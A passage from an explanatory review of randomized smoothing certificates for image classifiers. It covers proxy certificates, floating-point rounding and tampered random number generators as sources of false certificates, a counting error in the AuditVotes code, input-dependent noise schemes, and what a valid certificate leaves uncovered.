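The proxy alone takes 39 times less computation than the full certificate, but its certified accuracy is 8 points lower at the smallest radius and 20 points lower at a radius of 0.50. Heavier calibration, which has to be done only once, recovers some of the loss. With a diffusion denoiser, a transformer and 20,000 draws for each calibration image, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 was 35.1%, compared with 48.2% for the full certificate.

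The fallback covers every image that the full certificate covers, at 1.3 to 2.4 times the speed for the radii in the table. But it doesn't restore the guarantee for each image, because images that the proxy accepts skip the full check. At a radius of 0.14, the proxy accepted some images that the full certificate had rejected, amounting to 2.3% of all images. Some of these may still be robust.

### When an average guarantee is enough

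A marginal guarantee requires the calibration images and the future clean images to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change any probabilities. The defender can't reuse training images for calibration, because the network behaves differently on them than on new images. The attacker may alter an image under the proxy scheme, but may not choose which clean images arrive. If the mix of images changes, the defender has to recalibrate.

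The 5% limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. In a CIFAR-10 test with a target of 1.6%, the rate varied between sets with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points at 500 calibration images and 0.3 at 5,000.

The error rate can also differ between classes. At a radius of 0.12 on CIFAR-10, about 6% of the images that the proxy accepted had no full certificate, but the rate was 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships. A separate threshold for each class would even out these differences, but would need more calibration images.

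Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend their method for uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing a large dataset, monitoring a model's robustness, or deciding which images need the full certificate. An average guarantee is enough for these uses because the user acts on the total or because a missed case does little harm. Each image needs its own guarantee when one false certificate would do serious harm, when a rare group of images matters, or when an attacker can search for an image on which the proxy fails and submit it repeatedly. Early stopping with a confidence sequence reduces the number of samples while keeping the guarantee for each image.

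## What else can make a certificate wrong?

A defender who takes a million noise draws can still issue false certificates, because the proof makes assumptions that do not depend on the number of draws. The unenforced sensitivity described earlier violates one of these assumptions. Another is that arithmetic is exact, which is not true of ordinary computer arithmetic.

### Rounding

A computer stores numbers to a fixed precision, usually 24 binary digits in a neural network, so it has to round when it adds noise to a pixel, and some sums never occur. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, illustrate this with a toy eight-bit format that can store both 6.5 and 2.125 but has no number that gives 2.125 when added to 6.5. The missing sums depend on the original pixel, so a noisy copy can reveal something about the image it came from. This can make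 a certificate wrong, because the proof needs the noisy copies of two nearby images to be hard to tell apart.

Voráček and Hein built a one-line classifier that exploits this trace. It takes a number, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and outputs 1 if the result is exactly the original number. They added noise with σ = 0.5 to a pixel of brightness 210/255, and all 100,000 noisy copies gave a 1. A Hoeffding bound then certifies a radius of 1.26, and a Clopper-Pearson bound certifies 1.9. A black pixel is within both radii, at a distance of 0.82, but only 46% of its noisy copies give a 1, so its label is 0.

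The effect is stronger for whole images because the traces add up. At σ = 1, when a pixel value changes by at most two brightness steps, about 1% of the noisy values that the original can produce may be impossible to produce from the changed value. If an attacker changes half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the altered image is about 0.99^1536, or two in ten million. In exact arithmetic, the distributions of noisy copies of the two images would overlap by at least 88%.

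Using such traces, Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier that gets certificates of radius 3 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew the test set could hide such a classifier inside a normal one to deceive a regulator, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests. A cheat could also use a network with a memory. The proof assumes that the network treats each noisy copy separately, so a network that output 0 for its first million inputs and 1 for all later ones would get false certificates.

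Their repair makes the rounding part of the network, which the proof allows:

1. Let the network see only pixel values that are whole brightness steps.
2. Compute, in high-precision arithmetic, the probability that Gaussian noise followed by rounding would shift a pixel by each possible number of steps.
3. Use random 64-bit integers to pick a shift with the right probability, and add it in exact integer arithmetic.

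With this procedure the one-pixel example gets a radius of 0.6, which is below 0.82. The repair hardly lowers certified accuracy for ordinary networks. For one CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without it. Rounding therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the published results much, although Voráček and Hein note that failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

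Certifying an image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, provided that all test images shared one set of noise draws. With new draws for every image, it took 31.7 seconds. Sharing draws keeps each certificate valid, but one unlucky set can produce false certificates for many images at once. The correction that Cohen and colleagues derived for certified accuracy assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to shared ones.

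Rounding can also distort the computed radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. They moved each input towards the boundary by the computed distance, then tried many of the closest numbers the computer can store. On random classifiers with up to 100 input features, this changed the label within the computed radius in about half of the cases, or about 5% when they also allowed for rounding in the measured size of the change.

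To deal with rounding error, Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation and reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on the random linear classifiers to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin instead isn't reliable, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data.

They also report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomised smoothing on MNIST, with a failure probability of 0.1%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and suggest two reasons. The attack seems to count a simple majority for the wrong class as a success, without a confidence bound, so some of the successes may be due to sampling error in the vote. It also tries many candidates in turn, which makes a chance success more likely.

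If the attack works, the integer procedure stops it. Interval arithmetic on the radius formula alone would not stop the one-pixel example, because the formula receives a correct vote share. The defender would also have to bound how rounding errors affect the network's answer to every noisy copy. Voráček and Hein estimate that layer-by-layer bounds for deep networks would allow an error to grow by a factor of at least 10³⁰.

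### Random numbers

The integer procedure assumes only fair coin flips, but an attacker may control the random number generator that supplies them. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with a generator they had tampered with. The strongest version of the attack raised the certified radius by more than half for 28% of the images whose label stayed the same. Accuracy changed too little to alert a defender who monitored only accuracy.

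The largest increase in certified radius was 81-fold, but the original radius was at most 0.01, because no image can have a certified radius above 0.80 with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 draws. Tampering with the random number generator can also lower the radii, which makes the defender waste computing time or give up on a prediction. Such tampering has a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency got a weakened generator into a standard and a widely sold software library.

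Standard tests can miss the tampering. NIST's test suite for random number generators allows samples as small as 100 bits for the three tests that proved most sensitive, but the subtlest changes showed up only in samples of more than 100,000 bits. Dahiya and colleagues also ran a statistical test on 5,000 values of the finished Gaussian noise, which caught most of the tampered generators they tried it on but missed one.

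They propose running several tests on the Gaussian noise itself, with larger samples of about 100,000 values, since no single test caught everything. They also want designers to treat the generator and the code that turns its bits into Gaussian noise as part of the system's trusted core, and to inspect both for backdoors. The full NIST suite takes hours to run, so a deployed system would need a separate, faster check.

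### Noise that the attacker knows

A random number generator can pass every statistical test and still be predictable. Most generators compute their whole sequence from a starting number called the seed, and developers often fix the seed to make results reproducible. An attacker who learns the seed can compute every noise draw in advance.

Confidence bounds hold for an image chosen without knowledge of the draws. Suppose a network labels 90% of the noisy copies of any image in some neighbourhood "cat" and 10% "dog", and the errors are so finely scattered that any small change to the image reshuffles them. The exact averaged classifier returns "cat" throughout the neighbourhood. If the defender takes a majority vote over five draws, a random change to the image has a 0.86% chance of producing at least three votes for "dog".

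With fresh noise, the attacker gains nothing by finding such a change, because the next vote will again be wrong only 0.86% of the time. But if the defender reuses five known patterns, the attacker can compute the votes privately and find, after about 117 attempts on average, an image that the defender mislabels every time. Blind search would fail against 100 patterns, but gradients can guide the search, and the confidence bound no longer limits the result. The attacker could use a similar search to find an image that gets an unwarranted certificate.

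Lucas and colleagues found a close match between fixed and fresh patterns, but this does not guarantee protection against such a search. Defenders who want certificates should draw the noise after the image arrives and keep the seed secret. An auditor who needs reproducible results can fix the test images first and publish the seed afterwards. Deterministic variants of smoothing need no random draws.

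The certificate in the cat example remains true despite the wrong label, because it covers only the exact classifier. For the same reason, anyone trying to disprove a certificate has to show, with fresh draws and a confidence bound, that the exact classifier changes its label on an altered image. One wrong vote on that image is not enough.

### Discarding noisy copies

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar met that standard in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (September 2026). They studied defences that discard noisy copies on which the network isn't confident and count votes only among the rest. If such a filter discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote for "cat", only 9% of all the copies are both kept and labelled "cat". The Gaussian proof limits how fast that 9% can change as the image changes, but not how fast the 90% can, because the share of copies kept also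 changes.

For example, suppose an image consists of one pixel with value −0.1, and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which the network labels "cat", and values above 1, which it labels "dog". Cat gets 18.4% of all the noisy copies and dog gets 13.6%. Among the copies the filter keeps, cat has 57.6%, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes when the pixel reaches 0, which is only 0.10 away. Putting 18.4% and 13.6% into the formula gives the correct radius of 0.10.

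The code released with a defence called AuditVotes makes this mistake. Its filter keeps about half of the noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images. At a radius of 0.5, the code calculates a certified accuracy of 60.07%, but the valid figure for the same classifier is 32.02%. Smoothing without any filter reached 39.17%, so the filter's apparent advantage came from the error. Khilji and colleagues then searched for label changes around 128 images and confirmed 12 inside the claimed radii.

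Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this and takes no extra runs of the network. The ordinary formula does hold for the remaining copies alone if the filter keeps a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A confidence filter doesn't guarantee that the region is convex.

### Noise that depends on the image

Some images tolerate more noise than others, which is a reason to choose σ separately for each one. But the certificate can then be wrong, because the altered image may get a different σ from the clean one. Suppose an image is a single pixel with value 0, and the network says "dog" for values between 0.4 and 0.6 and "cat" for all others. With σ = 1, the network labels 93% of the noisy copies "cat", and the certified radius is 1.47. If the attacker moves the pixel to 0.5 and σ stays at 1, it still labels 92% of them "cat". But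 if the system chooses σ = 0.05 for the altered image, the network labels 95% of the copies "dog", so a change of 0.5, about a third of the certified radius, is enough to change the label.

Sun and colleagues solve this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) by proving that σ only has to be constant within the certified ball. Every image in the ball then gets the same noise, and the usual guarantee applies there. The method works in two stages:

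1. A first model, smoothed with a fixed noise level, chooses σ from a short list. An ordinary certificate gives the radius within which this choice cannot change.
2. A second model classifies the image using the chosen σ, and gets its own certified radius.

The final radius is the smaller of the two. In the one-pixel example, σ changes somewhere before 0.5, so the final radius would also be below 0.5. The failure probabilities of the two stages add up, so each stage gets half of the total allowed failure probability. With 100,000 draws and a total of 0.001, this split lowers the largest certifiable radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

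Dual smoothing takes about 60% more computation at prediction time than ordinary smoothing. Some earlier methods kept σ constant by storing a region around each image already processed, so the result for an image depended on the images before it. Others allowed σ to vary only slightly. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues certified 15.6% to 20.0% more images than earlier input-dependent methods at radii from 0.5 to 1.0.

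Noise can also vary between the pixels of one image. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each pixel value its own noise level σᵢ, for example less noise at the centre of a photograph than at its edges. Dividing every value by its σᵢ turns this into ordinary noise, so the standard proof covers all changes δ with

√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) ≤ R

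where R is the radius for noise of size 1. The certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. With two values, noise levels of 0.25 and 1, and vote shares of 90% and 10%, R is 1.28. An attacker can then change the second value alone by up to 1.28 without effect, but the first only by up to 0.32. The ordinary 2-norm radius is therefore 0.32.

Hong and colleagues also report a measure based on the ellipsoid's volume, which is 0.64 in this example. They say it isn't a formal guarantee, so it isn't comparable with ordinary radii.

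The proof works when the noise levels are the same for every image, as in two of the three versions by Hong and colleagues. In the third, a network chooses the levels for each image. Hong and colleagues recognise that noise which changes with the attack would break the guarantee, so their theorem keeps the levels chosen for the clean image. However, their prediction algorithm computes the levels from whatever image it receives. A defender who receives an altered image does not have the clean one, so the classifier in use is not the one that was certified. Certifying that the noise levels stay constant, as dual smoothing does, would close this gap.

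### Changes and errors that a valid certificate doesn't cover

Rotations and shifts usually exceed a certificate's norm limit, as Cullen and colleagues point out. Shifting a CIFAR-10-sized picture of narrow black and white stripes sideways by one pixel can change all 3,072 values by the full range, a 2-norm of 55, although a person would hardly notice. In audio, according to *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026), adding noise to the sound wave and adding it to features computed from the wave both give valid certificates, but the two can't be compared. A defender has to match the noise to the changes an attacker could make.

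Robustness also does not extend far beyond the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own classifiers with projected gradient descent, averaging over 1,000 noise draws at each step. According to Dahiya and colleagues, the attack succeeded on ImageNet 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% of the time at twice the radius.

A certificate can also protect a wrong label, so a large radius is not evidence that an image is genuine. Cullen and colleagues argue that only a missing certificate is a reliable signal, which a defender can use to decide which images need another check.

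An attacker may not need a wrong label if they can make the classifier abstain. If a content filter lets through every image on which the classifier abstains, an abstention helps the attacker as much as a misclassification. If the filter sends those images to human reviewers, an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers. The system therefore needs a safe default for abstentions and enough capacity to handle them.

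Cullen and colleagues also recommend showing certified radii only to trusted users, because an attacker can use a radius to work out which changes are not worth trying. In earlier work they used this information to find adversarial examples more successfully than existing attacks did. Hiding the radii helps only against attackers who lack the weights, since anyone with the weights and the noise level can compute them. They also propose using certificates alongside other security controls and developing shared, open code that outsiders can audit. Their example to follow is OpenDP, a differential privacy library whose developers check both the code and the proofs. An audit of this kind could have caught the counting error in AuditVotes.

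Cullen and colleagues argue that a partial guarantee may be worse than none, because the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections and so leave the whole system less secure. This is plausible, but they cite no study of how people who rely on certificates behave.
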